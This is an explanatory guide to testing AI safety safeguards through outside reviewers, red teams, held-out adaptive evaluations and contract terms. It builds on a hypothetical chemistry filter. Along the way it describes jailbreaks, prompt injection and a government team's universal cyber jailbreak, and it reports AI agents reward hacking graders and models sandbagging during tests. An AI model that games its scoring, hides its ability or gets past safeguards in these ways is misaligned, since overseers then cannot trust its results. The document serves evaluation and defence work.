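# Testing an AI safety mechanism with outside reviewers, red teams and held-out adaptive evaluations

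## What is being tested, and why the developer's own tests fall short

A safety mechanism, sometimes called a safeguard or defence, is a technical measure that a developer adds to an AI system to stop it from causing a stated harm. For example, it might refuse dangerous questions or limit what the system can do with a user's email. Developers test their mechanisms before release and often publish the results, but outsiders have later broken many that passed. Outside testing, by people who did not build the mechanism, takes three main forms: an invitation to break the mechanism, a held-out adaptive evaluation, and an independent review.

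### An example: the chemistry filter

Suppose a company runs a public chatbot and worries that somebody will use it to make a toxic gas. It adds a second, smaller model as a filter, which reads each draft answer before the user sees it and replaces it with a refusal if it looks dangerous. The filter is the safety mechanism, and the stated harm is practical help with a chemical weapon. The company also needs a *threat model*, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know, and what time and money they have. The attacker could be one person with school chemistry, an ordinary account and a month of free evenings. A state laboratory would be a different threat model, and it may well get past a filter that stops the lone attacker.

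A *break* is an attempt that defeats the mechanism by a criterion the testers set in advance. For the filter, the criterion might be that two chemists, working from a written guide, agree that an answer contains a usable step towards the gas. Without a criterion set in advance, people argue afterwards about whether a vague answer counts. A *jailbreak* is an input by which a user gets the model to do what its mechanism should prevent, and a *universal jailbreak* is one method that works on most or all of the harmful requests in a domain. In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in something the system reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its own user's wishes. The chemistry filter does not protect against prompt injection and is not meant to.

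Two rates describe how well the filter works. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, that end in a break. If testers make 1,000 attempts on 50 dangerous questions and get 20 breaks spread over 10 of the questions, the rate is 2% by attempt but 20% by question. A report that gives one of these numbers without saying which is of little use. The *false refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that the mechanism blocks. It is needed because a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but also blocks harmless requests, such as a chemistry student's homework questions.

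A *static test* uses a fixed list of attacks, such as 200 known jailbreaks that the company runs every night. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker revises the attack based on how the mechanism works or how it responded to earlier attempts. A test is *held-out* if its cases, attack types or attackers played no part in developing the mechanism. Being adaptive and being held-out are separate properties, though people confuse them. For example, a fixed list of prompts that the filter team has never seen is held-out but static. If the team attacks its own filter and revises its attacks as it learns what works, the test is adaptive but not held-out.

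*Red-teaming* is an organised attempt by people or programs to make a system fail as an adversary would. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to American war games between blue teams and enemy red teams, and then to cybersecurity. AI developers borrowed it, and participants at a CSET workshop in December 2024 acknowledged that the field still has no best practices for it. A *bug bounty* is a standing or time-limited offer of payment for breaks that meet published rules. An *independent review* is an outside examination of a mechanism's design, code, operation and supporting evidence, and may involve no attack at all. The result of any of these tests depends on the access level and the harness. The *access level* is how much testers can see and use, from the public chat window up to the filter's internals and documents. The *harness* is the tools,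 prompts and control software around the model during the test. For example, a script that sends a thousand requests an hour tests a system differently from a person typing.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the broken defences

Cryptographers learned long ago to distrust secret designs. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published "La cryptographie militaire", with six rules for military ciphers. Under the second rule, a cipher must stay secure even if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret, and an army can change a key far more easily than a whole system. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's articles online, points out that designers don't have to publish the method, only treat it as public while creating it. On that reading, the chemistry company may keep its filter's code private but can't count that privacy as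 part of the filter's strength.

Research on adversarial examples shows how developers' own tests can fall short. These are inputs, usually images, that an attacker alters so slightly that a person sees no change but a classifier gets the label wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Their developers had argued that the defences held even against an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. The paper broke six completely and one partly, each under the threat model its developers had chosen. All seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which made standard attack algorithms fail without providing the claimed robustness. Almost no defence paper reported an adaptive attack in 2017, and nearly all did by 2020, but developers' tests still missed weaknesses.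 *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen newer defences, almost all of which their developers had tested adaptively, and circumvented every one using existing tools. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the results. The defences were not a random sample, since each illustrated a distinct idea, but the paper reported every defence Tramèr's team had picked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for twelve language model defences, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a persistent cycle in which defences are proposed and then broken.

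### The limits of testing your own work

Attackers in the image studies had access to the classifier's internals, which a member of the public typing into a chatbot does not have. The break rates in those studies are therefore weak evidence about the chemistry filter. The studies are more useful as a record of the mistakes competent researchers made when testing their own work.

Part of the trouble is that ordinary product testing isn't designed to find the failures an adversary would cause. In *Security in the Real World*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier contrasts engineering against random faults with engineering against an adversary who repeatedly makes exactly the wrong thing fail at exactly the wrong time. Trial users don't behave like that, so he gives beta testing no chance of finding a security flaw. That may be a bit strong, since CSET sees some use in limited releases, which show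 red-teamers how people actually behave with a model.

Testers inside the company also share the designer's assumptions. *Schneier's Law* holds that anyone, from clueless amateur to best cryptographer, can create an algorithm that he himself can't break. An engineer who expects amateur attackers builds the filter to stop amateurs and then tests it with amateurish attacks. Something similar happened in one of the ICLR papers, which dismissed a stronger kind of attack as computationally impossible and reported that its classifier kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack it did try. Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to run the stronger kind, and accuracy dropped to zero. CSET notes that a company's predictions about its model's impact also determine who sits on the red team and which scenarios they try.

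Tramèr and colleagues found that developers commonly test a new defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without asking how to adapt it. Their informal theorem is that for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. Surviving existing attacks is therefore little more than a sanity check. Writing a new attack doesn't guarantee a good test either. The developers of one of the thirteen defences designed two attacks specifically for it, and both did worse than the off-the-shelf attack, which should have been a warning. A better attack cut the accuracy of one version of that defence from 35% to 15%.

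Tuning a defence on its own tests also makes the results misleading, in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the chemistry filter misses 30 of the company's 200 test prompts, and the engineers retrain it until it misses none. The perfect score shows that the filter catches those 200 prompts, but not how well it would catch others. One of the ICLR 2018 defences used a classifier trained against an attack its developers had designed, and they measured 80% accuracy against that same attack. Athalye's team reduced the accuracy to 30%, clearly worse than a similarly trained classifier without the new defence. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* (Schneier, 1999) compares such a process to an engineer whose first three bridges collapse after a day, three days and two weeks, and whose fourth has stood for a month, which is little reason to trust it. Athalye's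 team proposes building the attack only after the developer has completely specified the defence, and building a new one whenever the defence changes.

Finally, the developer has an incentive to stop testing early. A failed attack makes the defence look good, so the developer has little reason to check whether the attack itself was faulty. Another of the thirteen defences was tested by its developers with two attacks that normally perform about equally well. One succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other over 32%. Tramèr's team thought the gap odd, read the code, and found that the attack program differed from the standard version, which the developers later said was deliberate. The team's own attack then reduced accuracy to zero on one set of images, and the defence flagged none of them. Neither study measured motives, and the developers may simply have missed the problem, but an attacker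 who wanted to succeed would have investigated the 8.5% result.

The rules of a test can also end an attack too early. Athalye's team objects to developers who cap the attacker's computing effort at, say, a few thousand steps, since making an attack ten times slower does not make the defence more robust. Computing effort does matter for the chemistry filter, because the threat model gives the attacker a budget. Testers should base the cap on that budget rather than on how long they are willing to run the attack.

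### One break against many failures

An attacker has to show one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that no way exists. Suppose the company claims that nobody who fits its threat model can get a usable step out of the chatbot. One tester who stays inside the threat model, meets the chemists' criterion and can repeat the result has refuted the claim, however many attempts failed before. (A claim about a rate, such as fewer than one success per thousand attempts, is different. A single break can leave it standing, and the testers have to count.)

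Failed attacks are some evidence that a filter is sound, but how much depends on how likely the testers were to find a hole if there was one. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 50% chance that the filter has a hole that attackers in the threat model could exploit. If the testers would find such a hole nine times in ten and they find nothing, the chance that one exists drops to about 9%. If they would find it only one time in ten, the chance drops only to about 47%. In general, if *h* is the chance of a hole before testing and *p* is the chance that these testers would find an existing hole, the chance that one exists after a clean test is *h*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *hp*). Nobody knows *p* exactly, but readers can't estimate it well enough to interpret a clean test unless the developer reports who attacked, for how long and with what access.

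CSET likewise argues that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. The results describe the system at one time and under specific conditions, but people then treat them as a guarantee.

Tramèr's team gives a good example of an apparent limit on an attack that deserves some trust. They initially expected one defence to survive, since its developers seemed to have done everything right, but it held up only partly. Accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% on one version and from 55% to 37% on another, and the team stopped there. They thought little was left to find because the defence and their attacks were both simple, and doubling the number of steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point. They still called the result empirical, which is fair, since someone might find a stronger attack.

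### What developers do better

Developers should still do most of the testing. The chemistry company's engineers know which parts of the filter they rushed. They can run their 200 prompts every night, fix the failures in the morning and test again. An outside team needs time to learn the system and may see only one version of it. A single red-teaming exercise shows the system at one moment, as CSET points out, so tracking changes requires repeating it regularly. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend time attacking their own defences by hand, because whoever proposes a defence is often in the best position to find its weaknesses.

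Developers also have access that few outsiders get. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, favours giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, and holds that outside assessment complements internal work without replacing it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) says that internal teams can provide early guidance on where outsiders should look, and can cover cases that outsiders cannot test because of intellectual property or legal concerns. Both accounts come from the developers' side, but outsiders do depend on developers for access. Tramèr's team could study its thirteen defences closely because each defence's authors had released the source code or supplied it on request.

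Outside testers still find weaknesses that developers miss. Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teamers working on DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found a category of requests that got past its defences against sexually explicit pictures, and that OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. They also value outside experts for reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest.

### Three kinds of outside test

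The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments that check the developer's evidence from those that apply the outsider's own methods. In the table below, independent review is the first kind, and red teaming and held-out adaptive evaluation are the second.

| Kind of test | Question it answers | What it cannot answer | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation to break the mechanism (red-teaming, bug bounty) | Can attackers with this skill, access and time defeat it? | Whether better attackers, or the same ones with another month, would succeed | Outside experts whom the developer recruits, specialist firms, or the public under prize rules |
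| Held-out adaptive evaluation | Does the claimed performance survive attacks that the developer did not prepare for and that change in response to the mechanism? | How the mechanism fares against kinds of attack that the evaluators did not think of | Academic groups and independent evaluation organisations |
| Independent review | Do the design, the code and the developer's evidence support the claim? | Whether the mechanism would stand up to a determined attacker in use | Assessors who know both the subject (chemistry, say) and how to examine a safety argument |

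These kinds of testing overlap in practice. Tramèr's team began each evaluation by reading the paper and the source code, guessed where the defence would fail, and then attacked it, combining a review with an adaptive evaluation. Reading alone would have missed a good deal. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reviewing a test's method cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test, and that documents describe the system its designers intended, which may differ from the one running.

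## Writing down the claim and what would refute it

A company that calls its chatbot "robust to jailbreaks" has not made a claim that an outsider could disprove. If a tester gets it to explain how to make a toxic gas, the company can answer that real attackers are less skilled, that the tester used last month's version, or that the instructions wouldn't have worked. The company and the testers should settle these questions before the test by writing down exactly what the mechanism must do, which results would refute the claim, and what the company will do about each result.

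### AISI's five principles

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI companies' models and safeguards, gives developers a five-step plan in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025). First, the developer states a requirement. AISI suggests taking a line from the company's usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for malicious cyber attacks, and rewriting it to say that the safeguards must prevent such use. A test can then refute the claim by showing that the safeguards failed to prevent it, which a test could hardly do if the company claimed only to forbid it. AISI also advises naming the attackers the requirement covers and the assumptions behind it.

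Second, the developer lists its safeguards. *System safeguards*, such as the chemistry filter, stop people with access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. *Access safeguards* keep attackers from reaching the model, and *maintenance safeguards* keep the other safeguards effective over time. Third, the developer collects evidence, for example from red-teaming and static tests, and brings in third parties to produce some of it or to assess it. Fourth, it plans regular retests, since new jailbreaks will appear. Fifth, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim. AISI would like outsiders to see and criticise that reasoning.

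AISI also offers a template, which it describes as lightweight in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The template turns the principles into concrete questions for the developer to answer. The five steps don't include a pass mark, so the developer has to set one. The field also has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI.

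### A testable version of the claim

For the chemistry filter, "robust to jailbreaks" could become this claim, with invented numbers: nobody with school-level chemistry, an ordinary account and $500 can get usable answers to five or more of 50 dangerous questions in 60 hours spread over 30 days, and the filter blocks at most 1% of harmless chemistry questions. The table gives the rest of the document.

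| Item | Entry for the chemistry filter (all details invented) |
|---|---|
| Harm | Practical help with making one named toxic gas |
| Threat model | One person with school chemistry, working alone, who knows that a filter exists |
| Version and configuration | Public chatbot 3.2 with filter 7 at its release settings and web search on; no changes during the test |
| Criterion for a break | The answer contains a usable step towards the gas, according to a written guide |
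| Grading | Two chemists who don't know whose attempt they are reading; a third decides if they disagree |
| Severity | Minor: a tester breaks one to four questions. Serious: a tester breaks five or more. Critical: one method works on 40 or more |
| Attacker's budget | 60 hours over 30 days, and $500 |
| False refusals | At most 20 of 2,000 harmless chemistry questions |
| Stopping rule | Twelve testers each use all 60 hours, whatever they find; if fewer than ten finish, the result is inconclusive |
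| Decisions | No break: release. Minor: repair, then release. Serious: no release until new testers have tried a repaired version. Critical: the same, and no chemistry answers in products that already use the filter. Too many false refusals: adjust the filter and repeat both tests. Inconclusive: repeat the test |

Severity levels matter because an attack that yields one usable step calls for a different response than a universal jailbreak, and people facing a launch date are badly placed to judge which they have. Developers set different thresholds. Anthropic's bounty, for instance, required a single jailbreak that worked on all ten of its questions.

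Without the stopping rule, the company could end the test after a first week in which testers found no breaks, or testers paid per break could carry on until they found one.

A result also applies only to the configuration the testers attacked. The GovAI report recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model, because a model's safeguards may differ between platforms or customers. If the chemistry company also sells the model to other businesses without the filter, a clean result on the public chatbot is no evidence that the unfiltered version is safe.

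### Why the claim must limit false refusals

The false refusal row immediately rules out a filter that refuses everything, which would otherwise pass because the twelve testers would spend 720 hours on it and get nothing.

No company would sell that chatbot, but milder versions are tempting. A filter that blocks every question containing the word "chlorine" might do better against attackers, but it would also block questions about swimming pools. The harmless test questions therefore have to be close to the dangerous subject, because almost any chemistry filter would look good on two thousand questions about holidays. For biology, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives examples of help that a filter should allow, such as explaining CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to a high-school pupil, or helping a graduate student whose PCR (a method of copying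 DNA) keeps failing.

The company must also measure both rates at the same filter settings. Otherwise it could make the filter strict when testing attacks and lenient when testing harmless questions, then publish two good results that no single version of the product achieves together.

### Matching the test to the attacker's resources

The 60 hours in the table come from the threat model, at two hours an evening for 30 days. It is harder to settle what software the testers may use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, includes a table that matches three kinds of claim to a harness and to the evidence a report should give. In shortened form:

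| Claim | Suitable harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task when testers draw out its best performance | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | The setup, the effort and cost, and why the setup is a credible stand-in for real use |
| System A does better than system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, in a shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | The shared tasks and setup, the cost, and known limitations |
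| Safeguards withstand an attack | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack by the attacker in question | The behaviour tested, the safeguard configuration, the attack strategy, the harness and the budget |

A harness that compares two chatbots fairly can be far too weak for testing a filter. OpenAI gives the example of AISI's test of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a custom harness that strengthened the attack. The attack worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. If the experts had stopped at simple prompting, their test could have supported only a claim about that kind of attack.

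OpenAI also warns that testers with too large a budget can make the opposite mistake and overstate how likely or severe a problem is. Developers have an interest in saying this, but it is correct, and it is why the chemistry company's threat model leaves out state laboratories. A break found by a state laboratory would still matter if the laboratory posted its method online, where the lone attacker could find it.

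The budget should also include the number of attempts. If each independent attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts, and an attacker with 60 hours can easily make 90 attempts. In their experiments on one model, one attack led another by 32 percentage points, but trailed it by 50 after the team changed how many answers each attack could collect and how one of them organised its search. For repeated attempts, OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate, because even a low rate is dangerous if the attacker can afford to keep trying.

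### How grading goes wrong

Twelve testers working 60 hours each could collect more answers than three chemists can read, so the first pass will probably need an automated grader. The crudest kind searches each answer for stock refusal phrases and counts a jailbreak if it finds none. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that existing automated graders, many of which looked only for a refusal, scored jailbreaks as significantly more effective than human judges did. It also found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so an answer can look like a successful jailbreak and still be useless.

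Nguyen and colleagues show how large the error can get. They tried eight attacks on three models, with 50 harmful requests each. By the refusal-phrase method, one family of attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases, the highest rate of the eight. A language model that also judged how specific and convincing each answer was gave the same family a success rate of 2.7%, the lowest. The team reviewed the 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 only restated the request in English. Another attack scored zero with a trained classifier and 37.3% with the language model, so a grader may miss successful attacks as well as count failed ones. Without human labels for each answer, the team couldn't count either kind of mistake.

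*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated graders with human labels on two sets of answers. The best grader, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and it wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attempts as successes.

Those are good figures, but when a filter is strong, even a small error rate can produce more false breaks than real ones. Suppose testers collect 1,000 answers, of which ten are real breaks. A grader that catches all ten but wrongly counts 5.8% of the other 990 as breaks adds about 57 false ones, so the measured attack success rate per answer is 6.7% instead of 1%. The grader would probably do better if most of the 990 were flat refusals, but the company would have to check.

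Overall accuracy can hide the problem. On Mu's second set, the grader from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time. But only 73 of the 330 answers were successful jailbreaks, so a grader that rejected every answer would have agreed with them 78% of the time. More than a third of the answers that JailbreakBench's grader counted as jailbreaks were failures according to the human labels.

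Grading a partial answer depends on how success is defined as well as on accuracy. In the first set, human annotators had labelled some answers partially successful, and Mu counted these as successes. That is reasonable for comparing graders, but a partial answer about the gas might contain the one usable step or nothing useful. A company that uses someone else's grader also accepts its definition of success. Human labels have errors too. Three annotators labelled each answer in that set, and their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

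AI agents can also get credit by exploiting the scoring, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In a capability test of GPT-5.4 cited by OpenAI, the independent evaluation organisation METR first estimated that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers excluded successes that came from reward hacking. Testers who use an AI agent to generate attacks on a filter should expect the same problem, since the agent may learn to satisfy the grader without obtaining anything dangerous.

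For the chemistry filter, the automated grader should only sort answers for the chemists. They should read everything it flags and a random sample of what it rejects, because a missed break makes the filter look safer than it is. To deal with fluent but useless answers, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards. The paper also discusses whether testers should know the correct answer in advance. The test is most realistic when they don't know it and are penalised for wrong submissions, since a real attacker loses time on bad instructions. Giving testers the answer makes the attack easier and so produces a more cautious estimate of the safeguards, but the developer then has to disqualify anyone who gets the model to repeat an answer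 they typed in themselves.

### From a test result to a decision

The chemistry company's pass mark is still arbitrary, since it could as easily have been ten questions as five. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) discusses what threshold a developer should set for a given level of risk, and cites the paper by Clymer's team, some of whom work at the institute, for one possible answer. That paper presents a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In it, a hypothetical developer claims that its AI assistant, with safeguards, does not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a threshold *T*. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

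Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get answers to them. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. Banning accounts would keep interrupting the work, so the developer instead tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their total. A separate team measures how long a ban actually delays someone.

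An *uplift model* then converts that time into risk. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long attackers keep going, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. The uplift is *R* with the protected assistant minus *R* with no assistant at all. In this model, safeguards work by delaying the attacker. If an attacker could put *Q* requests a day to an unprotected assistant, and getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) extra days, then the chance of success that he would have reached on day *r*/*Q* comes only on day *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*).

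Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 answers give an attacker a 10% chance of success and that he can get two a day from the unprotected assistant, so he needs 30 days. If the safeguards add another 90 days, he needs 120. If half of all attackers would persist for 30 days but only one in fifty for 120, the safeguards have removed much of the risk, even though all 60 requests eventually get through. A claim of this kind can therefore be true even if the safeguards are broken many times, as long as the breaks take long enough.

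Three policies tie the estimate to decisions. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below *T*. It keeps testing after release, possibly through a bug bounty. If the estimate is heading above *T*, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they show how to check it by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass *T*, so a month was fast enough.

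Most of the inputs are expert guesses, and the paper describes the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Some of its assumptions are false, though Clymer's team argues that a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. Too much caution would burden companies with repeated false alarms. Still, an outsider can dispute the guess that one attacker in fifty lasts 120 days, while a claim like "robust to jailbreaks" is too vague to dispute.

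The approach works badly when an attacker needs only a few answers or can cause harm within days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats to future work. The chemistry company should find out how many answers its attacker needs. If three are enough, the pass mark of five questions is too lenient, and a month is far too long to leave a known vulnerability unfixed.

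## Choosing the testers, their access and their terms

The chemistry company's plan calls for twelve testers but doesn't specify who picks them. Suppose the company picks twelve consultants it already knows, limits them to the public chat window and keeps a veto over their report. It can still call the test independent, since none of the twelve is on its staff. Anyone judging the result has to check each arrangement separately, because testers can be independent of the company in one respect and heavily dependent on it in another.

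### Five questions about independence

Whoever selects the testers influences how likely they are to find a flaw, and hiring weak testers is the easiest way to get a clean result. A testing firm that hopes for more work has a reason to phrase bad news gently, even if its fee for this job is fixed. The people who set the scope can leave out awkward parts, such as questions in languages other than English. Control over access includes deciding which version the testers see and for how many days.

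The fifth question is who may publish the results, and a bad answer can undo good answers to the other four. Suppose the filter has a hole and each outside team has a 50% chance of missing it. If the company commissions five separate teams, the chance that at least one misses the hole is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. If the company may also choose which reports to publish, it will almost certainly have a clean one to show, even if every team reports honestly.

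METR, a non-profit evaluator, is independent of AI companies in some respects but not others. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR has autonomy over its methods and takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from some free use of their products. It also disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. This conflict of interest is real but mild, and readers can allow for it because METR disclosed it.

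### Who can do the testing

The table gives the usual arrangement for five kinds of tester. Individual contracts differ.

| Tester | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | The government, with the developer's consent | Taxpayers | The institute, within its official remit | The developer | The institute, within what it agreed with the developer |
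| Non-profit evaluator | Usually the developer, by invitation | Donors, the developer or both | Both, by negotiation | The developer | The evaluator, often after the developer's review |
| Commercial firm | The developer, as client | The developer | Mostly the developer | The developer | Whoever the contract names |
| Academics | Themselves | Universities and research grants | Themselves | Nobody, for published code and models; otherwise the developer | Themselves, unless they signed terms for extra access |
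| Uninvited researchers | Themselves | Themselves | Themselves | The developer, through its ordinary terms of use | Themselves, at their own legal risk |

Government institutes seem the strongest choice in principle, but governments can change their remit and they need the companies' consent to test. The UK's AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the defence think tank RUSI. The United States refocused its equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on national security in 2025. AISI's experts needed six hours to find the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 described earlier. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber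 jailbreak. But AISI could not properly test that configuration. As Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out, the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked.

Non-profit evaluators often know a subject well but get too little time. SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine its Astra model before release. It got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a standard for disclosing working conditions and conflicts of interest that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed this to the companies having "all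 the bargaining power".

A commercial firm may be the practical choice when a company needs many testers by a fixed date, but the firm may have other business with its client. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic as evaluators. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and the two companies' press releases did not mention the possible conflict.

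Academics do best on four of the five questions, but they often have poor access. Tramèr's team chose its own targets and published what it found, and it also had the targets' source code. A university group that wanted to examine the chemistry filter, however, would have to use the public chat window or sign whatever agreement the company offered.

### What each level of access lets testers find

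Hurel and colleagues use three access levels. With *black-box* access, testers can send requests and see the answers, but get only basic documentation. *Grey-box* access adds some inside information, such as the model's raw reasoning, the developer's standing instructions to it and the developer's own test results. It may also let testers *fine-tune* the model, meaning train it further on their own data. *White-box* access covers everything, including the *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model), the training data and the design documents.

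Black-box testing suits the chemistry company's threat model, because the lone attacker has only an ordinary account. But it is a poor way to find out why an attack failed. If the twelve testers get nothing usable, the filter may have stopped them, the main model may have refused by itself, or the model may not know how to make the gas. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that people who see only inputs and outputs can get the causes of a model's behaviour wrong.

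Testing with the safeguards removed separates these explanations. Some groups that tested cybersecurity and biology for OpenAI received models both with and without safety measures, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI also has *helpful-only* models, which it trains to answer any request, harmful or not. Suppose equally skilled testers spend equal effort on three versions of the chemistry chatbot. They get usable answers to 40 of the 50 questions from a helpful-only version, 15 from the ordinary model without the filter, and one from the full product. The model's own refusals then blocked 25 of the questions and the filter blocked 14. If the helpful-only version had answered only two, the full product's low score would have been due more to the model's ignorance than to the filter, and the test would have shown little about how well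 the filter would work on next year's more knowledgeable model.

Many models write out a chain of reasoning, or reasoning trace, before they answer. OpenAI let several organisations read these traces directly, which allowed them to look for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse when it detects a test. A chemistry answer with a useless final step looks like ignorance on its own, but the trace may show that the model worked out the correct step and then decided to leave it out.

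Internal documents can reveal gaps that testers could not find by prompting the public chatbot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for deeper access partly on the grounds that many risks depend as much on the controls and procedures around a model as on the model itself. For example, a company's monitoring may not cover every place where it uses the model. At the chemistry company, a deployment list might show that the phone app sends its answers through last year's filter.

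More access doesn't always make a test more relevant, because a tester who reads the filter's design documents may find a break that the lone attacker might never have found. The tester should check whether the same attack works from an ordinary account and report what access was needed to discover it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a company shouldn't rely on the documents staying secret, but the time an attacker needs without them still matters to a claim about 60 hours.

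### Keeping that access secure

Companies have good reasons to limit outside testers' access to an unfiltered model. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of outside testing: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, jailbreak or safety bypass, accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence. They map these risks against the types of access, rate the severity of each combination, and assign countermeasures to the developer, the evaluator or both. The ratings are based on three workshops and consultations, involving 39 experts in all, rather than on counts of incidents. Google supported the project, and developers gain from treating access as dangerous.

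The countermeasures follow ordinary security principles. *Least privilege* means giving each tester only the access the task needs, and *need-to-know* and *data minimisation* limit information in the same way. *Time-bound access* ends on a set date. *Assume breach* means planning as if an intruder has already got in, and *proportionality* means matching the precautions to the risk. The chemistry company might let three of the twelve testers use the unfiltered model, on company laptops in a company office, with logins that expire after two weeks. The other nine could work from home with ordinary accounts.

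These precautions can also protect the test from the company. If the company keeps testers' prompts, its engineers can train the filter on them, and the prompts are then no longer held out for the next test. OpenAI offers some testers *zero-data retention*, which means it doesn't store their requests. The chemistry company should offer the same for any questions its testers want to reuse, and have those testers keep the records needed for grading.

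Security is a reason to limit access, but developers can also use it as an excuse. Hurel and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers restrict access out of security concerns and evaluators then lack the information they need. They found no common framework for describing how much access an evaluator has. A developer that refuses a request for access should therefore say which risk it is worried about and what arrangement would reduce that risk.

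### The contract terms OpenAI published

Few outsiders see the contracts behind these tests, but in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside organisations that test models before release. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's definition of confidential information covers what the company tells them, the work they produce for it, the terms of the agreement, and the outputs of any unreleased OpenAI model.

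Testers may use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but they must first submit it to OpenAI and get written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit its grounds for refusing approval. One excerpt is looser in that confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers' non-commercial publications may include results from versions that OpenAI has made generally available.

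OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published after its review, so the approval rule has not blocked all outside reports. Outsiders can't tell from the published reports whether the review softened any of them or held others back. A tester bound by these terms would need permission even to tell readers about the approval rule, although OpenAI has now disclosed it. The chemistry company could fix most of these problems by listing in the contract the only grounds on which it may remove text, setting a deadline for its review, and letting the testers publish the terms.

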